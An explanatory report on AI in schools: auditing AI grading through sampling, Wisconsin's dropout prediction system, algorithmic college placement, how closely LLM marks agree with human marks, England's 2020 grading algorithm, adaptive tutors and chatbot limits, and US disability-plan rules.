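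When teachers can't grade everything themselves, they can focus on the outputs most likely to be wrong. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) recommends that a grading assistant flag uncertain or inconsistent cases for the instructor. Suppose the tool flags 40 of the 200 grades, including 14 of the 20 errors. If the teacher reviews only those 40 and is no more careful than before, she corrects 7 errors and changes about 1 correct grade to a wrong one. That leaves about 14 wrong grades, compared with 19 when she reviewed all 200. If having more time for each grade lets her catch 80% of the flagged errors, about 10 wrong grades remain.

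The other 6 errors are certain to get through because the tool graded those papers with high confidence and did not flag them. A school can find such errors by **sampling**, which means having a teacher grade some randomly chosen unflagged papers without seeing the proposed grades. If 10% of the tool's grades are wrong, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one error. To find a fault that affects only a few students, such as those who write in a second language, the school needs a separate sample of their work.

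Sampling can also reveal a bias too small to notice in any one exam. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI tool's marks on handwritten university exams correlated closely with human marks (0.97) but were 0.68 marks higher on average. That difference could still move a student across a grade boundary, so a school that finds such a bias should correct it for everyone and then review the exams near the boundaries by hand.

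Logging overrides takes little effort, but a log records only how many outputs teachers changed, and the same 12% override rate can result from excellent or harmful review. To find *c* and *w*, a school has to compare both the tool's grade and the reviewed grade with an independent one. A single teacher's sample is too small, since 40 papers would contain only about 4 errors, but ten teachers could pool their samples to get about 40 errors. A school could also plant a few wrong grades, as the researchers did in Greece, and remove them before any student sees them. It would have to tell teachers beforehand and use the results to judge the arrangement rather than individual teachers.

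Training may help too. In experiments set in a medical context, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that AI's errors and biases influenced people's decisions less when people had been warned about them. Megalokonomou doubts that a general warning is enough. She told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, and her team is developing training to show teachers this.

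All of these measures need protected time, which a school can create partly by asking for fewer reviews. The teacher who had 18 seconds for each of 200 grades could use the same hour to spend a minute on each of the 40 flagged papers and 20 chosen at random. A minute is enough to check a short science answer but not to read an essay, so a school that wants essay grades reviewed has to give her more than an hour.

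## Whether the tools judge students better than educators do

If an AI tool judges students better than a teacher does, the teacher makes the results worse by overruling it. Comparing the tool with a perfect judge is misleading, because the real alternative may be a counsellor with several hundred students or a teacher marking her sixtieth essay. Few studies compare a tool with the educators who would otherwise make the decision. The main study of dropout prediction compares individual risk scores with a simpler forecast, and the best experiment on placement compares an algorithm with a test. Studies of grading do compare AI with human graders, but the graders often disagree with each other.

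### Predicting who will not graduate

Overall accuracy is a bad measure of an early-warning system. Suppose 100 of a district's 1,000 students will not graduate, and a system flags 70 of them and 135 others. It misses 30 students, and about a third of its 205 flags are right, but it judges 835 of the 1,000 students correctly. A counsellor who predicted that everyone would graduate would be right about 900 students but wouldn't find any who needed help. A school needs to know how many of the struggling students the system finds and how many others it flags by mistake.

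Wisconsin's figures were close to these. Its Dropout Early Warning System predicted how likely every public middle school student in the state was to finish high school within four years. Each year the state trained new models, mostly combinations of decision trees, on earlier students' records. The models used more than 40 facts about a student and the school, including test scores, family income and race. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders.

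| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | Just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | 83% | Nearly 97% |

Most students with the high-risk label graduated on time. The low-risk group was so large that, at these rates, it contained more than a third of the students who didn't graduate on time. Still, the scores ranked students much better than chance. Given one student who graduated on time and one who didn't, the scores put the two in the right order about 80% of the time.

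The scores were less reliable as probabilities. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students had graduated on time. But Perdomo and colleagues found that about 80% of non-white students with scores of about 60 graduated on time. A counsellor who relied on the score would have put these students' risk of not graduating on time at 40%, about twice the actual rate.

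None of this shows whether the software was better than the counsellors, because the study had no predictions from counsellors to compare with the scores.

### False alarms and places in the queue

The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) followed an investigation in which the news site concluded that Wisconsin's predictions didn't work and might be worsening educators' views of students of colour. The site had obtained the state's own 2021 analysis, in which the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students.

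Perdomo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite problem. Among students who really had an 80% chance of graduating on time, white students scored about 35 and non-white students about 60. A lower score means a higher predicted risk, so a school that worked through its list from the bottom would have reached the white students first. It would also have reached students without disabilities before equally at-risk students with disabilities.

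Both findings can be true if the false alarm rate means, as it usually does, the share of future graduates who get a flag. Take two invented groups of 1,000 students:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will not graduate on time | 250 | 60 |
| Flagged | 400 | 60 |
| Flagged correctly | 180 | 18 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 55% | 70% |
| Share of future graduates flagged | 29% | 4% |

A flag is more likely to be correct in group A than in group B, but a future graduate is over six times as likely to be flagged in group A. Which difference matters more depends on how the school responds to a flag. If flagged students get tutoring, students in group B whose risk the system exaggerates have an unfair advantage. If teachers expect less of flagged students, the 220 wrongly flagged students in group A suffer most.

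One student told The Markup they were "thrown for a loop" when they learned that the state used race to predict students' futures. The student thought the state should use the predictions to improve conditions in high-risk areas, such as the schools the student had attended on the north side of Milwaukee.

### Whether a flag changed anything

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label helped students by comparing those who only just received it with those who only just missed it. A student got the label if their score plus a margin of error, usually about 3 points, was below 78.5. With a 3-point margin, a student scoring 75 was labeled high-risk and one scoring 76 was labeled moderate-risk, though the two were otherwise almost identical. If the label brought useful help, the first student should have been more likely to graduate.

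The label raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12, so the data are also compatible with no benefit. A 5-point rise would be large, roughly the difference in graduation rates between a below-average Wisconsin school and a good one. The comparison covers only students near the cut-off, so it can't show how the label affected a student with a score of 30, whose difficulties a counsellor might have noticed without it.

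The weak result may have more to do with how schools responded than with the predictions. The state recommended that schools look at high-risk students first but did not require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state also gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what they did. Without those records, nobody can tell whether the help failed or the students never got any.

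There is little evidence from elsewhere. In a federal trial, researchers randomly chose about half of 73 Midwestern schools to adopt an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others. Perdomo and colleagues report no other effects, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failure. A year was too short to measure effects on graduation.

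Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the state's data about each student and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. They tested both models on about 40,000 students and looked at the 11% whom each rated most at risk. In the group chosen with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group chosen with only school and district data.

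They argue that this difference hardly matters. If tutoring adds 5 percentage points to each student's chance of graduating, tutoring 1,000 students from either group produces 50 more graduates. This result depends on their assumption that tutoring works equally well for everyone who isn't already nearly certain to graduate. If tutoring instead prevents one in eight failures to graduate, it produces about 49 more graduates in the first group and 40 in the second, so individual scores have some value.

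Using school data also requires no file on each child, and it can direct money to smaller classes or better buildings as well as to tutoring. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts, so improving those schools, much as the student from Milwaukee suggested, could have a large effect. But using school data overlooks struggling students in successful schools. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying their result to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

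In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) paused the system and withdrew its data, saying it wanted to explore tools that better met schools' needs. The state's on-time graduation rate then reached a record 92% in 2024–25, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. That doesn't prove the system was useless, because students who graduated on time in 2025 had started high school in 2021, when counsellors could still see their scores.

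### Placing students in college courses

The evidence on placement is much stronger, because researchers randomly assigned students to be placed by an algorithm. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) reports an experiment at seven community colleges in New York State between 2016 and 2018. The colleges used a standard test, ACCUPLACER, to decide whether new students could start college-level maths and English or had to take remedial courses first. Students pay for remedial courses, which don't count towards a degree.

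The algorithm was a linear regression, fitted separately for each college and subject. It estimated a student's chance of getting at least a C in the college-level course from the test score, high school grades and other facts, such as years since leaving school. It did not use race or gender. Teaching staff saw how many students each possible cut-off would admit and how many of them would probably pass, then chose cut-offs that would keep pass rates the same. The colleges then placed 12,526 students by either the test or the algorithm, without telling students or their instructors which.

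| First-term effect of using the algorithm | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in the college-level course | +6.6 points | +32 points |
| Enrolled in it | +2.6 points | +14 points |
| Passed it | +1.9 points | +7 points |

The algorithm let in many more students than the test did, and students in the algorithm group still passed 63% of the college-level credits they attempted, compared with 64% in the test group. Students whom only the algorithm would have admitted were at least 10 percentage points more likely to pass than students whom only the test would have admitted. The gains in credits lasted at least two and a half years among the earliest students.

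Black students' placement in college-level English rose more than white students'. Women's placement in college-level maths rose more than men's, which did not clearly rise. Hispanic students' placement in college-level maths also rose, but less than white students'.

A gap in placement may be fair if one group is less prepared, so Bergman and colleagues compared students who were equally likely to pass. Colleges can seldom make this comparison because they have no results for the students they kept out. But at one of the seven colleges, the test or the algorithm would have admitted nearly everyone, so the researchers could observe almost the full range of students. The table gives their lower estimates, in percentage points, of how far each method disadvantaged equally able students.

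| Comparison | Test, maths | Algorithm, maths | Test, English | Algorithm, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black students, compared with white | 15 | 6 | 21 | Under 1 |
| Hispanic students, compared with white | 14 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Women, compared with men | 13 | 2 | None | None |

The algorithm was clearly fairer than the test at this college, though it still disadvantaged Black students in maths. The results could differ at colleges with different rules about who takes the test.

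The experiment is good evidence against relying on a single test, but it does not show that software places students better than educators do, because no teacher or adviser made placement decisions in it. Much of the algorithm's advantage also came from teachers' judgement, in the form of high school grades. Test scores typically explained less than 1% of the variation in who passed English and about 10% in maths. Grades, which record the judgements of many teachers over several years, explained about another 10% in each subject.

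Because of the same gap in the records, a school can't assume it could build an equally good algorithm itself. In English, a model trained only on students whom the old system would have let in had nearly twice the prediction error of one trained on almost everybody. In maths, the two models were about equally accurate. A school couldn't tell from its records which of these cases applied to it.

### AI marks and human marks

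AI grades match human grades much more closely in some studies than in others. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025, covering models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA, and found that agreement depended heavily on context.

Even a small change to the task can affect how closely AI grades match instructors' grades. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When the models relied on their own knowledge of sociology, they tended to grade more generously than the instructors, and their grades matched the instructors' only moderately well. When the models had model answers to compare against, their grades matched the instructors' closely.

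The most informative recent study is *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three English universities. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best version for each model, and tested it on the rest. The table shows how closely each model's ranking of the assignments matched the university's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

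| University | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Nottingham | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

GPT-5.4 came closest at Cambridge but was the weakest of the three at the other two universities. No version of the instructions was best for every model or every university. Giving the models the full marking scheme helped none of them and made Gemini's marks considerably worse. A marking scheme may still help a teacher check an AI grade, but a school can't assume giving it to the AI makes the grade more accurate.

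All three models bunched their marks too close to the middle. When university staff marked two assignments 10 marks apart, the models typically put them only about 3 apart. On average, they marked work that staff had failed or nearly failed about 12 marks too high, and first-class work about 12 marks too low. An assignment that deserved a first, with 74 out of 100, might get 62 and drop a whole degree class. A tool with this fault could look accurate in a class of mostly average students and still misjudge those who most need help or harder work.

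Asking a second AI model to check the first would do little to fix this. The three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. Each model gave nearly the same marks when it graded the same work five times, so inconsistency does not explain the errors. The models' marks depended more than the staff's on features of the writing such as vocabulary and sentence complexity. That could penalise students who know the subject well but write in plain sentences or in a second language.

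These were university students, and the models had no previously marked examples to learn from. The models might do better with examples from the same course. But a vendor's figures from one school are weak evidence of how a tool will perform at another, so a school would have to test it on its own students' work and repeat the test whenever the model changed.

### How far human markers disagree

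The staff's marks were also an imperfect standard. Corsi and colleagues cite older British studies in which two people marked the same work. In one psychology degree, the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units. In another study, of university exam answers marked blind, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.72. The models' results at Cambridge fall within the range for human markers, while those at the other two universities fall just below or well below it.

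Disagreement between markers also limits how well any tool can appear to do. Suppose that each mark reflects the true quality of the work plus some random error, and that two markers' marks correlate at *r*. Even a perfect judge's marks would then correlate with one marker's at only √r:

| Correlation between two markers | Best possible correlation with one marker |
|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 0.72 | 0.85 |
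| 0.93 | 0.96 |

If Cambridge's markers were as inconsistent as those in the first row, GPT-5.4's 0.67 would be almost as high as possible. If they were as consistent as those in the last row, the model would have a lot of room to improve. Corsi and colleagues couldn't tell which was true because they had only one final mark for each assignment. To find out whether a tool is better than a teacher, a school would need to have several people mark the same papers independently, then compare both the tool's marks and the teacher's with the average of the other markers' marks.

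Averaging different markers' grades removes random errors but not prejudices that most markers share. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation* cites research showing racial and gender bias in teachers' evaluations and a "halo effect", where a teacher's earlier impression of a student affects later grades. It also cites evidence that marks differ before and after lunch and change during long sessions of marking without a break. Hiding students' names reduces some of these biases but does nothing about fatigue.

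Teachers' bias also depends on how they mark. In a 2020 experiment, the education researcher David Quinn showed 1,549 US teachers the same piece of a child's writing, with a name in the text that suggested the author was either Black or white. Teachers rated the supposedly Black child's work lower when they judged only whether it was at grade level, but he found no evidence of bias when they used a marking scheme with clear criteria. A school worried about unfair grades may therefore be able to improve teachers' marking without replacing it. It can't assume that AI would be fairer, since a model that rewards a certain style of writing may disadvantage some of the same students.

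### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 England tried replacing teachers' grades with ones calculated by an algorithm for a whole year group. The government had cancelled summer exams because of the pandemic. Schools submitted the grade that teachers thought each student would have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, expected many of the grades to be too generous, so it used an algorithm to bring them into line with earlier years' results.

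For most classes, the algorithm kept the teachers' ranking but replaced their grades. It based the number of each grade a school received mainly on the school's recent results, adjusted for the current students' earlier exam results. It then assigned those grades in order of rank. An outstanding physics student could therefore miss a top grade because previous students at the school had rarely earned one. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools because they have more such classes.

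When students received their A-level results on 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. A-levels largely determine university places in England, and students protested. Four days later the government and Ofqual replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers' wherever the teachers' were higher. The share of A-levels awarded an A or A* rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before.

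The jump suggests that Ofqual was right about teachers' generosity, at least by the standard of earlier exams. But it doesn't show which students' grades were too high, and students took no exam that could have settled this. The algorithm was designed to make the national results resemble a normal year's, and it came close. But students wanted grades for their own work, which a school's past results can't determine. Similar information about schools might be suitable in Wisconsin for deciding where to send tutors, because a student who gets unnecessary tutoring loses little.

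### Why the better predictor should not always decide

A tool can accurately predict an outcome that is the wrong one for the decision. Wisconsin's system predicted graduation within four years, so a student who took a fifth year after a serious illness counted as a failure. A counsellor who knew about the illness might sensibly encourage the student to take the extra year.

The seven-college experiment shows how much the choice of predicted outcome can matter. The colleges' algorithm predicted whether a student would pass the college-level course, but the student needs to know which course would leave her better off. Suppose she has a 40% chance of passing college maths now, and a 25% chance of ever passing it if she has to take a remedial course first. The algorithm would correctly predict that she will probably fail college maths, but putting her in the remedial course for that reason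 would lower her chance of passing.

Bergman and colleagues estimated how each placement affected the credits students earned, and found that only about 10% of students benefited from remedial maths and 6% from remedial English. An algorithm that placed students by predicted benefit instead of by their chance of passing would change 63% of maths placements. More accurate predictions of who would pass would not have corrected these placements.

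A correct prediction may also help nobody. In the invented district, identifying 70 of the 100 students who will not graduate does not help them if the school has no tutor to offer, or if they are leaving because their families need them to earn money. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that Wisconsin's main difficulty was finding help that worked, rather than finding the students who needed it. A counsellor who identifies only 50 of the 100 but persuades 10 of them to stay does more good than software that identifies 70 students, none of whom stay as a result.

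Even when a prediction leads to useful help, accuracy can't determine where to put the cut-off. Suppose the district could find 85 of the 100 students instead of 70 by accepting 300 false flags instead of 135. If a flag leads only to a friendly conversation, finding 15 more students is probably worth the extra false flags. If it moves students to an easier course, the mistakes would harm 165 more students. The software can estimate how many students each cut-off would find and how many it would wrongly flag, but somebody who knows what the school will do with the flags has to choose the cut-off.

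## Who should control practice and help while a student is learning

An adaptive tutor may choose twenty exercises for a student in one evening, and no teacher can approve each of them. Students, teachers and software can each control some of the choices about practice and help. The useful test of any arrangement is what students can do afterwards without help, including managing their own study and passing exams.

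### How an adaptive tutor picks the next exercise

Adaptive tutors usually select problems by estimating what a student knows, as *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery* (2024) explains. One common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, stores a probability *p* that the student has mastered each skill. It also needs a slip rate *s*, the chance that a student who has the skill answers wrongly, and a guess rate *g*, the chance that a student without it answers correctly. A third number, *t*, is the chance that she learns the skill by working on the problem. After each answer, the tutor first revises *p* in the light of the new evidence:

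after a correct answer: p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

after a wrong answer: p′ = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

It then allows for what she may have learned from the problem:

new estimate = p′ + (1 − p′)t

Suppose the tutor estimates a 0.60 chance that a student has mastered adding fractions, with a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.10. If she answers correctly, p′ is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.08), or 0.87, and the new estimate is 0.88. If she answers wrongly, p′ is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.32), or 0.16, and the new estimate is 0.24. A second correct answer would raise the estimate from 0.88 to 0.97, above the typical threshold of 0.95, and the tutor would move her on.

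If she mistypes the first answer under these settings, she needs three correct answers in a row (raising the estimate to 0.63, 0.90 and then 0.98) to pass the threshold, so she does four problems instead of two. With a slip rate of 0.30, the same mistake would lower the estimate only to 0.42. The vendor usually chooses the slip rate, and neither she nor her teacher is likely to see it.

An override may change the next task without changing the estimate, depending on how the vendor built the tutor:

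| Override | Next task | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The student skips a problem | Probably another problem on the same skill | Stays at 0.60, unless the tutor counts a skip as a wrong answer |
| The student asks for a hint | The same problem | Falls to 0.24 in a tutor that counts hints as wrong answers |
| The teacher assigns the next topic | A problem on the new topic | Stays at 0.60, so the tutor may return to fractions later |
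| The teacher marks the skill as mastered | A problem on a new skill | Rises above 0.95, even if the teacher is mistaken |

If asking for a hint lowers an AI tutor's estimate of what a student knows, a student who wants to finish has a reason to guess instead. A teacher who moves a student on from fractions for one lesson may find the student back on them the next day, because the tutor is still using the old estimate.

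### Choosing the exercises

Long before chatbots, experiments on giving students control of their learning had mixed results. According to the review of earlier work in *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025), some found that control over pace, order or content improved learning, while others found little benefit, or found that it harmed beginners who had no guidance. Students tended to be more engaged and satisfied when they had choices, even if they learned no more.

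The usual compromise is shared control, such as letting a student pick from a few problems the software has selected. *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (2026) cites evidence that such limits can reduce overpractice, or extra work on a skill the student already has. The paper uses simulated students to examine which ways of choosing tasks need limits, since trying each combination in real classes would be expensive and might give some students poor lessons. A simulation can estimate how many problems a student would waste by always picking the easiest, but it is much less informative about whether having a choice would make a real student work harder.

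The best recent evidence for letting software choose practice problems comes from a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei, Taiwan (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). Students had a chatbot and worked through practice problems either in a fixed order or in an order that an algorithm adapted to each student. Those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam taken without AI help.

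That would move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues say the gain equals six to nine months of schooling "by some estimates", which makes a modest effect sound very large. Their analysis suggests that the adaptive order worked mainly by keeping students more engaged. But the experiment compared it with a fixed sequence, so it can't show that the algorithm chose better than the students or their teachers would have.

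### Teachers who can see where students are stuck

A teacher who leaves the exercises to the software still has to decide which student to help. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes Lumilo, smart glasses that show a teacher live data from an AI tutor. An icon floats above each student's head, and a red question mark means that the student probably won't master some skills without extra help. The teacher can also see which skills those are and examples of the student's recent errors.

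Teachers often used these examples to second-guess the software. In one class, the glasses indicated that a seventh grader might be off task. The software had detected the behaviour correctly but could not show the reason for it. The teacher thought the behaviour was out of character, asked how the student was feeling and learned that the student had just been through a break-up.

Holstein and Aleven tested the glasses in 18 middle school classes with eight teachers. They randomly assigned each class to have its teacher wear the full version of Lumilo, a limited version that only let the teacher view students' screens from a distance, or no glasses. Students took a test before and after two lessons of solving linear equations with the tutor. Among the 286 students in the analysis, those whose teachers had the full version learned the most.

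Part of the gain came from the glasses alone. Tes' *Smart glasses teachers help pupils learn* quotes the researchers' suggestion that students may have worked harder because they knew their teacher was watching. Even with the basic glasses, students were less likely to try to "game" the program.

The live data in the full version also led teachers to spend much more of their time with students who had done badly on the first test. Those students improved more than similar students in the other classes, while students who had started with high scores did about equally well in all three conditions. Visits averaged about 24 seconds, so a teacher could visit thirty students in about 12 minutes.

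These teachers improved the tutor's results without having to override its exercises. All had taught middle school maths for at least five years and had used AI tutors before, so a new teacher might use the same data less effectively. The students had only two lessons and took the second test soon afterwards, so it is unclear how much they remembered later.

Software can also suggest which students should work together. *Designing Hybrid Human-AI Orchestration Tools for Individual and Collaborative Activities* tried pairing controlled by students, teachers and AI with about 118 students and three teachers at a US middle school. In *Pair-Up*, researchers tested their own pairing software with five teachers and 199 students over 22 class sessions. Both studies focused on how people experienced the pairing, and students again wanted more control than teachers were ready to give.

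Neither study settles which policy leads to more learning. Nagashima and colleagues summarise earlier research in which teachers often wanted more control over grouping because students don't always make choices that help them learn. A school could check whether that is true of its own students by randomly assigning classes to the three policies and then testing students individually, because a pair's joint work doesn't show what each student learned.

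### Suggestions that a tutor can ignore

In one-to-one tutoring, a human tutor can decide whether to use AI's help with each message. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave human maths tutors a button to use during online chat sessions. Pressing it made GPT-4, an AI model, draft three replies to the student, each using a different teaching strategy. The tutor could send one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all.

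The trial took place in a school district in the southern United States over about seven weeks in spring 2024. It included 783 tutors, who worked with 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6, and the researchers randomly gave about half of the tutors the button. Students had to pass a short test without help before starting the next lesson. They passed in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the button and in 62% when their tutor didn't.

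Tutors used the button in only 29% of the sessions where they had it. If the button affected only those sessions, it raised their pass rate by about 14 points. Tutors with the button more often asked students to explain their reasoning and gave less generic praise such as "Good job".

Among students of the lower-rated tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. This suggests that the tool helped weaker tutors most, but their gain was not statistically significantly different from other tutors' gains. The trial also found no significant effect on end-of-year maths scores, but this was a weak test because most students had few sessions with a tutor who had the tool. The researchers estimate that a full year with the tool would raise scores by only 0.024 standard deviations, and that they would need about 16,000 students to confirm it.

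The tutors' freedom to refuse suggestions may have been important. The researchers cite earlier work in which AI models that chose their own teaching strategies often repeated the same few strategies. But all the tutors in the trial were free to refuse suggestions, and students never received them directly, so the trial can't separate the value of the tutors' choices from the value of the suggestions. The paper's first author worked part-time for the tutoring company.

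A later trial in British classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), reports that LearnLM, an AI model for teaching, helped students correct misconceptions as well as human tutors alone did. The researchers measured this immediately. They acknowledge that testing whether the learning lasts would require giving each student only one kind of support and following them for months.

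### Chatbot help with and without limits

Success during practice can be a poor guide to learning when a chatbot supplies the answers. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had one instructed, with input from teachers, to give hints rather than answers, and a control group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

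| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot limited to hints | 127% higher | About the same |

An early version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* suggests that students used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch". In both AI groups, students decided when to ask for help. The limits that protected their learning were part of the set-up, so a teacher could use them without approving individual replies.

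Limiting the chatbot to hints prevented most of the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns that this doesn't prove students learned more with it than without AI. Their practice scores more than doubled but their exam scores didn't improve, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the chatbot was very successful.

Newer experiments suggest the danger is less general. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students who had used AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

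Students in this experiment chose how to use the AI, so those who treated it as a tutor may simply have been more interested in learning. They were also older than the students in Turkey and used the AI for one timed assignment rather than regular maths practice. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys in which 54% of college students in science and technical subjects used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. A school that leaves the choice to its students should expect both uses.

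Shortcuts also weaken adaptive tutors, which treat a correct answer as evidence of knowledge. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an analysis of logs from the adaptive maths platform ALEKS, concludes that generative AI has reduced the time students spend on problems and how much they learn from them. Four of its authors work for the company that owns ALEKS, and FutureEd's *From the Field* notes that the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

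Copying would mislead a tutor that uses this formula. If the girl in the fractions example pastes in two correct answers from a chatbot, the tutor's estimate for her rises from 0.60 to 0.97 and it moves her on. Her teacher might see nothing wrong on a display like Lumilo's. The vendor could allow for copying by raising the guess rate from 0.20 to 0.60, but a student who does her own work would then need five correct answers in a row to move on, instead of two.

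Older results on adaptive tutors still apply fairly well to supervised lessons where students can't open a chatbot, but they are much less reliable for homework. When students use a tutor at home, teachers need to give an occasional short test on paper to know whether the tutor's estimates reflect what students know.

### Exam scores and the ability to direct one's own study

Help that raises a student's exam score may leave her less able to plan and monitor her own work. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured both outcomes in two five-week experiments in physics classes at a high school in southwest China. The school bans smart devices in classrooms, so students handed in problems on paper and received printed AI feedback. In the second experiment, the feedback usually came the next day.

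That experiment compared two ways of controlling help. Some students named a problem and asked for a hint, an explanation of the concept or more practice. Others only named a problem, and an algorithm decided which help to send. A control group got neither. The table shows the effects in standard deviations for 266 students, grouped by their earlier exam results. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

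| Outcome and group | Student chose the help | Algorithm chose the help |
|---|---|---|
| Exam, top third | +0.38* | +0.31 |
| Exam, middle third | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| Exam, bottom third | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Self-direction, top third | −0.33 | +0.18 |
| Self-direction, middle third | +0.03 | −0.11 |
| Self-direction, bottom third | −0.55* | −0.10 |

When students chose their own help, the strongest did better on the exam, but the weakest did no better and reported managing their own study less well. This is some evidence against the argument that students learn to make decisions by making them, at least if they start without support.

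The comparison between the two arrangements is weaker than the asterisks suggest. For the top third, 0.38 and 0.31 are far too close to show that either arrangement was better. Fewer than half of the students who were offered help used it, and students rated their own self-direction on a questionnaire. The algorithm was also crude. For students who had recently asked for a lot of help, it picked at random between another practice problem and an explanation.

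In the earlier experiment, with 121 students, the software made more of the decisions. Teachers had students report their homework errors, and the software gave them the same problems again two and seven days later. When AI hints were added, the weakest third scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on the exam than similar students who got no extra problems. The strongest third showed no clear gain and reported a drop of 0.48 in managing their own learning.

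AI was probably not the main cause of that drop, because strong students who got the same problems with only the workbook's answers reported a larger drop, of 0.97. Perhaps the repeated problems replaced a way of studying that already worked for them. The effect sizes are uncertain because these groups were very small, with 39 students in the weakest third across all three conditions.

Helping students direct their own learning doesn't automatically raise exam scores either. Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 81 graduate students in which software recommended study habits, such as setting goals, rather than exercises. The students became better at managing their learning, but their academic results didn't clearly improve. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* similarly finds that AI mentoring can help disadvantaged students regulate their own learning if it isn't allowed to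 supply answers and focuses on strategy and reflection.

A school could therefore start struggling students with exercises and hints that the software selects, then let them choose between two or three options, and offer more choices as they improve. A teacher could judge when a student is ready for more choice by asking her, before a short paper test, which questions she expects to get right. If the girl working on fractions expects eight correct answers and gets three, she isn't yet a good judge of what to practise next, regardless of the tutor's estimate.

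## Decisions about students with disabilities

A teacher can decide alone when a student is ready to choose her own fractions exercises, but US law requires a group to decide what support a student with a disability will get. AI tools can now write much of what the group reads and signs, and a draft can determine the decision before the group has discussed it.

### Who must decide under US law

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) requires IEPs. Like Section 504, it entitles the students it covers to a free appropriate public education (FAPE), meaning schooling that meets a student's individual needs at no cost to the family.

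| Step | IEP, under IDEA | Section 504 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The school needs a parent's consent, then usually has 60 days | The school must evaluate the student before first placing him |
| Eligibility | Qualified professionals and the parent decide | A knowledgeable group decides |
| Plan | The IEP team, including the parents, writes it | A knowledgeable group writes it |
| Placement | A group that includes the parents decides | A group that knows the student, the data and the options decides |
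| Dispute | A hearing officer decides, then a court | An impartial hearing decides, then a review |

The federal IDEA regulations (eCFR, *Evaluations and Reevaluations*) require a school to use a variety of assessments. It may not use "any single measure or assessment as the sole criterion" for deciding whether a child has a disability or what education the child needs. Each assessment must be valid and reliable for its purpose, and trained staff must administer it according to the producer's instructions.

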